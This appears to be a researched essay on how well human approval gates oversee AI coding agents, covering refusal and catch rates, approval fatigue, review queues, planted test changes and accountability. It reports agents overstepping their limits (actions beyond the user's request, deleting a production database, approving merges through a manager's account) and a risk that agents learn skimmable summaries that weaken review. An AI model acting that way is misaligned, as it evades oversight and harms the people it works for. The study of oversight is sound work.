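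The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
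| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These testers caught little of what auto mode missed. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked and only 5% of those it allowed. Having a person check every command as well would have raised the catch rate from auto mode's 89.0% to 89.6%.

People also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same people as they tired. The late group may include more careless testers, because those who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Fatigue probably explains much of the drop, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

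With so many testers, the true rate for people like these is probably between 12% and 16%, but it is harder to know how far the result applies elsewhere. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it broke. An engineer whose own production database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. On the other hand, the commands in the test were clearly dangerous, while a harmful change to an alarm can look just like a useful one.

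The study also covers only one kind of decision, a quick yes or no to a single command in the middle of other work. The reviewers in the running example spend 10 minutes on each change, so they may not be as careless as people clicking through prompts, but it would be unwise to assume a 90% catch rate without testing them.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, and a reviewer who refused every command would catch every dangerous one. Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the comparison. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions.

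People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) analysed data from 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action refused about 60% of those actions. In another group, an automated reviewer blocked about 54%, so people did at least as well as the software.

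Several things could explain the difference. Participants were supposed to refuse more than a third of the actions, so refusing was routine. There were only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language, and everyone had practised on examples first.

Fewer prompts alone didn't help, however. Yan had a third group write standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of overreach the group blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people asked to approve every action. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. People may choose "ask" to keep control, but they won't necessarily refuse an overreaching action when asked.

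### Why a refusal rate is not a catch rate

In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts and 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic thinks the 3% suggests that many users click reflexively, though it allows that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The refusal rate can't separate these explanations, because it mixes good refusals with mistaken ones:

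refusal rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The share of changes that reviewers refuse doesn't show how many harmful ones they catch. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 weekly changes are harmful and reviewers refuse 30 changes, or 3%. They might have refused all 10 harmful changes and 20 good ones, or 30 good changes and no harmful ones. Their catch rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Similarly, the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous plans, because a user might refuse a plan that doesn't fit the request or uses the wrong software library. Refusing a plan also wastes little work, since the agent hasn't built anything yet and can write another.

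Still, people refuse plans 13 times as often as single actions, and someone who objects that a plan misunderstands the task has probably read it. A plan sets out what the agent intends while the user is still thinking about the goal, whereas a permission prompt may show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper traces 105 of 290 reports of agents' file problems partly to inadequate user review. In 80 of the 105, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to support a decision, so reading it more carefully wouldn't have helped much. Some reports involved both problems.

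These figures suggest that people's time is better spent reviewing plans than individual commands, which software can check. But Anthropic's experiment swapped a command, not a plan, so it can't show whether people would notice a dangerous step in a plan. Inserting such a step and counting refusals would test this better than comparing 3% with 39%. The agent may also depart from the plan after someone approves it, so its actions would still need checking.

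### Experienced users interrupt more

Some people stop approving each action and watch the agent instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses Claude Code data from late 2025 and early 2026, reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

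Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A new user who approves each action can object at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. That seems plausible, but then more interruptions don't necessarily indicate more vigilance, because some of them replace objections that users would have made at the prompt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

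Claude classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17%. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons that Anthropic lists. The data therefore show that experienced users stay involved, but not how often they catch dangerous actions.

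A person may also not have time to interrupt. The typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, and the agent that deleted a production database did so in nine seconds.

On complex tasks, Claude stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. These questions could catch misunderstandings nobody was watching for, but only when the agent recognises its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

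Anthropic concludes that a rule requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its tester study does support it. Neither study justifies removing approval from the few actions that nobody can undo. By Anthropic's estimate, only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its public programming interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, the organisation would have eight irreversible changes a week and could spend an hour on each. (The real share would probably be higher, since all of its changes affect live services.)

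### Why attention fails

Reviewers' inattention is partly a reasonable response to how rarely changes are harmful. Suppose a careful reviewer becomes suspicious of 90% of harmful changes and 5% of good ones. In a week with 1,000 changes, 10 of them harmful, the reviewer would have 9 justified suspicions and about 50 false alarms. About five in six suspicions would therefore cause a delay or an awkward conversation for nothing. A reviewer who learns from this will become more reluctant to refuse changes, and will then miss more of the harmful ones.

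Staying alert is also physically difficult. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about industrial control rooms, cites older experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms had to do this monitoring. Making operators keep a log wouldn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a reviewer who must type a reason for every approval may do so without thinking about the action.

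People respond less to something they have seen many times, an effect called habituation. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviewers' experience to 0.79 in the last tenth.

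Some of this trust may have been justified, since developers updated the agents during the study and the researchers didn't measure code quality directly. Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the pattern better. Reviewers' own experience predicted approval, while the calendar date added little, and the typical pull request didn't get smaller. In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell over roughly the same months. These findings are good reasons to doubt that reviewers were becoming more lenient in general, but they don't rule out that the agents improved. Even late in the study, these reviewers approved far less readily than people answering permission prompts, so code review doesn't inevitably become automatic.

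Asking people to review more actions can make a system less safe if their attention declines as they go (approval fatigue). *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this result with a model of a tiring reviewer, not an experiment on people. As a rough illustration, suppose a reviewer clicking through prompts in one sitting catches 17% of harmful changes among the first 50 changes and 5% after that. If the reviewer sees all 1,000 changes, with 10 harmful ones spread evenly among them, they stop about 0.6 harmful changes on average. If good sorting narrows the list to the riskiest 100, with 8 harmful ones, they stop about 0.9.

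Automation bias affects even attentive reviewers. When an agent presents a recommendation with a fluent case for it, a reviewer who has not worked out their own answer may treat the explanation as evidence that someone has checked. Jarmak cites an experiment in computational pathology in which time pressure made errors from automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. If the same is true of incident response, the approvals people give during an outage are the most worrying.

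Approvers may also lack situation awareness. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An engineer who answers an approval request between other tasks gets no such preparation. A request to loosen an alarm might look sensible to someone who doesn't know that another team switched off the backup alarm that morning.

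Bainbridge's main argument is that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks while taking away the practice that would prepare them. An engineer who no longer diagnoses routine faults gets worse at diagnosis, but still has to step in when the agent can't diagnose a fault. The more reliable the automation, the less practice people get. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

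Reviewing is also harder if the organisation uses an agent because it makes better decisions than people do, since it isn't obvious who is right when the reviewer and the agent disagree. Bainbridge called monitoring of this kind an impossible task. Software reviewers have an advantage over Bainbridge's operators because they can often run a test instead of relying on their own judgment.

Governments have often relied on human oversight without resolving these problems. Green (2022) compared what 41 policies on overseeing government algorithms expected of people with research on how people use such systems, and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies require. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, then submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm. Jarmak cautions against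 applying Green's finding directly to software, where a reviewer can inspect the exact change, run tests and delay the release. But the demand for evidence applies just as well to a company with an approval gate.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) take Bainbridge's argument further. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that extended work with AI agents erodes the attention, judgment and skill people need to supervise them. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment.

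The evidence for declining attention is better than the evidence for declining skill, because Anthropic's testers and Yu and colleagues' reviewers were overseeing agents. For skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely more on studies of people who use AI to do a task, such as doctors performing colonoscopies with AI assistance and people writing essays with a language model. An engineer who leaves every diagnosis to an agent is in a similar position to those doctors, but one who still diagnoses faults and only approves the agent's routine changes may lose much less skill. Some of the other support comes from developers' personal accounts, which show that the work is tedious but not how much harm people miss.

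They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success when training agents, tired reviewers could teach the agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review less likely. This is a reasonable worry, though they present it as a risk, not something they observed.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent requests authority to act, often as part of a long plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Anthropic's usage data give some support to the view that people will adapt, since users changed how they supervised agents as they gained experience, but it is unknown whether the new habits are safer.

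Of the proposed remedies, deliberate friction has the best evidence, such as asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the agent's, or asking "what evidence would change your mind?" before an important approval. Jarmak summarises a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which 199 people made decisions with AI advice. Measures that forced them to think reduced their overreliance on the advice, while explanations did not. Some overreliance remained, and people gave the most effective measures the worst ratings. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

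An organisation that judges friction by how much its staff like it will therefore tend to remove the versions that work. It also has to watch for people who type meaningless answers to get past the question. Drawing on a study of 20 programmers, Jarmak suggests using friction where people are hurrying through work they think they understand. If each answer takes two minutes, requiring one for all 1,000 changes would take 33 hours a week, while requiring one for only the riskiest 100 would take just over three.

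Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. Mitchell and colleagues cite older research on automated systems, including a study of boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotation for reviewers of agents' code, but didn't test it. Their results don't show whether reviewers recover during a break. If people habituate with each review and don't recover, rotation only spreads the problem over more people. The organisation could test rotation by having some reviewers alternate weeks and comparing their catch rates with everyone else's. An engineer who is new to the payment system may also miss what a regular reviewer would notice.

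Skill practice means regularly doing the underlying work without AI. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator time where that wasn't practical. The evidence for skill practice is mostly that unused skills fade, which doesn't show how much practice is enough. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge would use them to teach general problem-solving strategies. If four engineers each spent two hours a week diagnosing an old incident without the agent, it would take eight hours of staff time a week. That seems worthwhile if they are the people who must take over when the agent fails.

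### Planting harmful changes to measure the catch rate

An organisation can test whether any of these remedies works by mixing known harmful changes in with the real ones and counting how many its reviewers refuse. Mitchell and colleagues call such test cases canaries. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Anthropic's study planted one harmful command per tester.

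The organisation could plant five changes a week, written to look like its agents' usual proposals. One might loosen the payment alarm, with a plausible reason attached. If a reviewer approves a planted change, the system must discard it. The reviewer then learns it was a test. Reading the five changes takes 50 minutes a week, at 10 minutes each.

The estimate takes time to become useful. If reviewers refuse 10 of the first 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If they have refused 50 of 100 after 20 weeks, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%, which rules out both 90% and 14%.

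Knowing the catch rate also makes the record of real refusals more informative. If reviewers stop *k* genuinely harmful changes, the number they miss is about

*k* × (1 − *c*) / *c*

If reviewers stopped five harmful changes in a week, that would suggest they missed another five at a catch rate of 50%, or about 31 at a catch rate of 14%. This estimate is reliable only if someone checks which of the refused changes were harmful, and if the planted changes are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

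That last condition is difficult to meet because people who write test cases tend to include dangers they already know about. As a result, the test will probably overstate how often reviewers catch unfamiliar ones. Past incidents and near misses are a better source of cases than imagination. Planting too many cases also distorts the result, because reviewers who expect frequent harm will look harder than they normally would. Planting five a week raises harmful changes from 10 to 15 in about 1,000, so they remain rare.

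Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the computer. Revealing each planted change after the decision should limit this problem, since reviewers won't blame the agent for mistakes it didn't make. The organisation should also tell staff in advance that it plants changes, but not when.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed case could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may adjust their work to score well. If four reviewers share five cases a week, each gets about 16 in three months, far too few to rank them fairly. It makes more sense to use the results to judge the gate than individual reviewers.

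The organisation could run the same cases past the automated reviewer to compare what people and software miss. People add a lot of protection if they refuse half of the harmful changes that the software allows, but if they refuse only 5%, as Anthropic's testers did, their time would be better spent on the agents' goals and plans.

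## What happens to review when agents produce more than people can read

Reviewers can stop only the harmful changes they have time to read. At 10 minutes a change, the organisation with 1,000 weekly changes already needs about 167 hours of reading a week. If the agents' output rose 45-fold and the staff stayed the same, each change would get 13 seconds, enough to read about 50 words.

### How fast output is growing

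Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*.

Other figures from Anthropic are much lower. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024. Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, also gives a factor of eight in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, but compared with 2021 to 2025. The gap may reflect a jump in output over the summer, but contributed code and merged code are also different measures, and a few very heavy users of agents can raise an average without changing the typical engineer's figure. For reviewers, the number of separate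 changes matters as much as the amount of code, and Anthropic reports that its merges per day grew more than tenfold. Useful work has probably grown less than any of these figures suggest. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff, the median estimate was roughly four times as much output.

Output can also grow more slowly. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes a software company whose merges on peak weekdays rose from about 30 to 74. Incidents rose roughly in proportion, so each change was about as safe as before, but the company had more failures to deal with. In the running example, 45 times the output with the same share of harmful changes would mean 450 harmful changes a week. Even if reviewers could still catch 90% of them, 45 would go live.

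Agents are also doing more of the exploring. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is uncertain. Someone still has to check the findings from research that agents lead.

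Scientists report a similar problem. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). On average, the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, yet about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. An untested hypothesis does no harm while it waits, and a longer list may contain better ideas, but a repair for a live service loses value while it waits.

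### Why queues lengthen so sharply

Review can fall behind long before an organisation's output rises 45-fold. Four reviewers can read 960 changes in a 40-hour week. If 1,000 arrive each week, the backlog grows by 40 a week, and after a year a new change would wait more than two weeks for review.

A fifth reviewer raises capacity to 1,200 a week, which looks comfortable. But changes arrive unevenly, and some take much longer to read than others. When several arrive together, they wait until reviewers have spare time to catch up, and busier reviewers have less of it. For a single reviewer, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average wait as

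*t* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *t* is the average review time and *u* is the share of working time the reviewer is busy. With 10-minute reviews, the wait is 10 minutes if the reviewer is busy half the time, 90 minutes at 90%, and 16.5 hours at 99%. Several reviewers sharing one queue do better, because a change can go to whoever is free first, but the pattern is the same. For five reviewers, the equivalent formula gives:

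| Changes a week | Share of time reviewers are busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83% | 7 minutes |
| 1,100 | 92% | 19 minutes |
| 1,150 | 96% | 43 minutes |
| 1,190 | 99% | 3.9 hours |
| 1,200 or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

Output rises by 19% from the first row to the fourth, while the wait rises about thirtyfold. These figures assume that changes arrive at random during working hours, that review times vary widely around 10 minutes, and that reviewers do nothing else. Waits would be longer if agents worked overnight and delivered 300 changes by morning.

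Yu and colleagues followed reviewers on public software projects and found that their median response time to an agent's pull request rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. The reviewers also commented less in the second half. A growing backlog could explain these changes, but so could a decision to leave routine agent work until later.

### Four ways to respond

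An organisation whose agents outpace its reviewers can hire more reviewers, slow the agents down, read each change less carefully, or read fewer changes. The table shows how far each response would have to go on its own:

| | 1,000 changes a week | 8,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire: reviewers needed at 10 minutes a change | 4.2 | 33 | 188 |
| Slow the agents: share of changes held back | None | 87.5% | 97.8% |
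| Read less carefully: time per change | 10 minutes | 75 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Read fewer: share of changes read | All | 12.5% | 2.2% |

With the invented costs used earlier, careful review of a change is worth $375 more than it costs, so even 188 reviewers would pay for themselves if the extra changes were as valuable and as risky as the first 1,000. Finding 188 people who know the payment system well enough to judge its alarms would be harder than justifying their cost.

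Slowing the agents keeps every change under human review but gives up most of what they could produce. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) objects that having a person read every line "simply caps agentic throughput at human review capacity", and argues for matching review to risk. The objection is strongest when the extra output is valuable, but many of the extra 44,000 changes might be small adjustments that nobody would have paid an engineer to make, and an organisation could do without those.

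Reviewers may start reading less carefully without anyone deciding that they should. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in summer 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They put each question about change over time to only some of the developers who had reviewed code before AI-assisted authoring. Of those asked, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. On thoroughness, 47% said they now fell short of their own standard more often, and 19% said less often. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only 9% of the people invited took part, so the exact percentages may not describe the whole company.

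Some of the change was deliberate. Developers agreed, by 71% to 14%, that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. That makes sense if software reliably finds the small errors, but a single wrong number can make a configuration change harmful.

Automated reviewers don't seem to have removed the burden of review. In the same survey, 78% of those asked thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than others did. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads lead people to adopt the tools, so this doesn't show that the tools make keeping up harder.

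Automated comments also give people more to read. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that its agent reviewers raised an average of 7.5 issues on pull requests of more than 1,000 lines, and that people still decide whether to approve them. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes removing human approval and basing merges on automated checks of tests, security and style. Changes would no longer wait for a person, but the organisation would depend entirely on the software to catch problems.

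### What people review on public software projects

The fourth response, reading fewer changes, is easiest to study on public software projects, which record who commented on each pull request. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests on projects with at least 100 stars, which are roughly users' bookmarks. Of these pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by other agents, and 16% had a person take part in the review.

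People take part in reviewing only a minority of pull requests, whether agents or humans wrote the code. In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, a person took part in 30.1% of 9,616 agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of 5,574 human-written ones. The comments differed more. About a quarter of people's comments on agent-written pull requests told an agent what to do, compared with under 2% on human-written ones.

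In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that human review of agents' work had become more common across 2,860 public projects. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, while the share for human-written pull requests stayed at about 14%.

In the average project, though, the only person who looked at 40.1% of agent-written pull requests was the one who had assigned the work to the agent. For human-written pull requests, the author was the only person in the discussion 21.5% of the time.

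| Study and sample | What it counted | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, all projects | No recorded review | 61% | Not compared |
| Duma and colleagues, projects with both kinds | No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| Same | Only agents reviewed | 41% | 35% |
| Same | A person took part | 30% | 31% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, all merges, early 2026 | No human review | 12% | 14% |
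| Agarwal and colleagues, average project, whole period | No human review | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Same | Someone besides the author took part | 25% | 48% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. The share with no recorded review drops from 61% to 29% when Duma and colleagues look only at projects with both kinds of pull request. They also include unmerged pull requests, some of which people probably ignored because they didn't want them, whereas Agarwal and colleagues count only merged ones. Timing also matters, because Duma and colleagues used the same dataset as Yu and colleagues, whose reviews ended in July 2025, when many projects were still merging agents' work unread. The 12% pools all merges near the end of the period, while the 34.5% also covers the earlier months and weights all projects equally, regardless of size.

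The comparison with human-written work also depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the person who ran it counts as an independent reviewer, and about 65% of agent-written pull requests had at least one independent reviewer, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent is only a tool, that person is checking their own work, and the agent-written figure falls to 25%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. For an approval gate, it seems safer to treat the agent as a tool, because a person who gave it a mistaken goal may not notice the mistake in the result.

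Agarwal and colleagues point out that rising review coverage is the opposite of the habituation that Yu and colleagues found. Both findings could be right, because a project can review more of its agents' pull requests while its regular reviewers look at each one less closely. Projects also seem to choose what to skip. Agents' merged changes to tests went without human review 69% of the time, compared with 25% for bug fixes.

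When people review agents' work, they often leave little trace. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 agent-written pull requests, excluding those reviewed only by bots. They found no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or corrected the code in 79% of the 364 merged pull requests, and no reason for the rejection in 33% of the 353 rejected ones. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent-written pull requests, or 22%. Comments are sparse on human-written work too. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), Khelifi and colleagues found that people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of human-written ones, but the median pull request in every group had no comments on specific lines.

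A missing review record doesn't prove that nobody read the change. Duma and colleagues note that a maintainer may read a change and merge it without commenting, which is sensible for a small, correct change. The records can also overstate review. Duma and colleagues count comments that say only "thanks" or "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports that 71 of 263 merges at one startup rested only on approvals that a coding agent had submitted through a manager's account.

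Light review has not yet caused obvious damage on these projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found no sharp rise in rework within 90 days of merging, in projects with more than 100 stars. The odds that a project later reversed a merged change ranged from half the baseline for the best agent to about 1.3 times the baseline for the worst. The agents may have written cautious code, or people may have given them easy tasks, so an organisation whose agents change live payment alarms can't assume the same result.

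### Ways to reduce the load

The organisation could reduce the work of review before it leaves any changes unread. The simplest control is a cap on the number of changes waiting for review. If agents had to stop proposing changes whenever 200 were in the queue, four reviewers working in order of arrival would get to each one within about a working day. The agents would have to choose what to submit, so the organisation would need to tell them which changes matter most. It would also need to limit the size of each change, or agents could get around the cap by packing more into each one.

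Newman and colleagues asked developers about remedies, and only 18% had seen teams block oversized pull requests. But about three in five of that group ranked blocking them among the two most helpful remedies they knew. The figure for assigning more people or hours to review was about one in three. These rankings are opinions, not measured effects, and a developer who has seen only two remedies will rank both in the top two.

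Ranking the queue keeps an urgent database repair from waiting behind 150 alarm adjustments, though it doesn't reduce the total work. It matters most when reviewers are nearly at capacity, because waits are long then. Changes at the bottom may then never reach a reviewer. These should expire after a set time instead of going live by default, which would turn a low rank into an approval. Fixed rules should do at least part of the ranking, as they should when changes are sorted by risk.

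Bundling saves time when many changes have the same purpose. Suppose a reviewer spends six of the 10 minutes learning about the service and four on the change itself. Reviewing ten alarm changes to one service takes 100 minutes if they arrive separately and 46 if they are bundled. If half of the 1,000 changes fitted into such bundles, the weekly total would fall from 167 hours to 122. A bundle also shows the combined effect of changes that look harmless individually.

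However, a harmful change is easier to miss among nine good ones, and reviewers already struggle with large changes. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% said pull requests were too large at least half the time. A bundle should therefore contain only changes made for a single reason, and reviewers should be able to reject one change without rejecting the rest.

The agent can also do more to show that a change is sound. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Respondents didn't reject AI-written pull requests as a class, but they were more willing to spend time on one if it had a limited scope, a reason that fitted the project, evidence beyond the routine automated tests, and a named person to maintain it after merging. When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them. The paper also cites an analysis of 278,790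 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

For a change to an alarm, useful evidence might include:

- how often the old and new settings would have sounded over the past 90 days;
- which real faults the new setting would have missed;
- what else monitors the same service;
- who owns the alarm.

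A separate program should run the comparison, because an agent's own account of its tests is only another claim to check. Reviewers can't rely on a fluent description either. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues said that pull request descriptions included the necessary context more often than before, but that authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change. Agents may be writing better descriptions while their users understand the code less well.

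If good evidence cut reading time by a quarter, the 122 hours left after bundling would fall to about 91, slightly more than two people's work. That would be a large saving at today's volume, but the organisation would still need 18 reviewers at eight times the volume and about 103 at 45 times. With a smaller team, it would have to hold changes back, leave more of them to automated review, or deliberately read only a sample.

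## Who is accountable when a person approves an agent's recommendation

An engineer who approves a change puts her name to it, even if she had only 13 seconds to read it. Suppose she approves an agent's proposal to make the payment alarm less sensitive, and payments then fail for six hours before anyone notices, costing $50,000. The log shows that a person approved the change, but not whether she had a fair chance of spotting the danger.

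### Four kinds of responsibility

People who ask who was responsible for the failed payments could mean at least four things:

| Question | Usual term | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Whose judgment changed the outcome? | Causal responsibility | The engineer's, but only if she might really have refused |
| Whose job was it to check? | Role responsibility | The engineer's |
| Who has to pay or face a penalty? | Liability | Usually the organisation, because employers generally answer for their staff's mistakes at work |
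| Who can explain and justify the decision? | Accountability | Whoever knows why the change seemed acceptable |

The first three come from *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018), which takes them from philosophical and legal writing. The fourth follows *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring. *Check the box!* defines accountability as the obligation to explain and justify a decision, and responsibility as the duty to do a task.

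The job of checking a change, influence over the outcome, liability, and the ability to explain the change can belong to different people. The engineer may have had the job of checking but no effect on the outcome, if anyone who saw the same screen would have approved the change. The organisation may be liable even though nobody there can explain the change.

Supporters of an approval gate argue that it keeps the four together, or nearly so, in one person. She has the job of checking, can stop the change, and can later tell customers why she didn't. Expecting their questions also gives her a reason to read carefully. A named approver may also counter what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task each feel less responsible for it. But *Check the box!* notes that this also happens when people share a task with an automated system. An approver may therefore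 feel that the agent has already done the checking.

### When nobody could have predicted the harm

Fair blame normally requires control. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have suitable alternatives. For a simple product, these conditions clearly divide responsibility between owner and manufacturer. If a candle in normal use burns down a house, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

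Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory don't fit this scheme. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to an office tower's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, meaning nobody had enough control over the machine's action to be justly held responsible for it.

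Matthias considered something very similar to an approval gate as a way to close the gap. For software that diagnoses lung cancer, "the trivial solution" would be for an expert to verify every diagnosis and take responsibility. Matthias rejected this because the software was for places with no expert available, and added that nobody would need the machine if every one could have an expert beside it. That last claim is overstated for the organisation with 1,000 changes a week, which has engineers and still saves their time by letting agents investigate. The objection is much stronger at 45,000 changes, when careful review would take 188 people.

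The gap also seems narrower for a business than Matthias suggests. The organisation can't predict which of next week's changes will be harmful, but it can expect about ten of them to be, and it chose to run the agents anyway. That seems to give it enough control over the risk to be responsible for it. According to *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm also thinks that people remain responsible even if a machine does most of the work, because they set its goals, start it and supervise it.

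Nyholm's argument leaves open which of those people should answer for a particular harm. The same paper describes John Danaher's view that machines are not suitable targets for blame, because they lack beliefs, intentions and moral understanding, and that blaming them rarely satisfies people. People may instead blame the nearest human, who is often the approver.

### Blame for the nearest person

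In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but they were acting on wrong information, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe where the problem began.

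The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is closer to an approval gate. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. All 228 people on board died. At extreme angles, the computer rejected the sensor readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. The certification rules treated an autopilot as working correctly if it gave the pilots a specified time to take over. Elish argues that only the pilots could have malfunctioned under those rules.

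An organisation can write the same flaw into its approval procedure. If the system counts as working whenever it displays a request and waits for an answer, every harmful change that goes live is by definition the approver's mistake.

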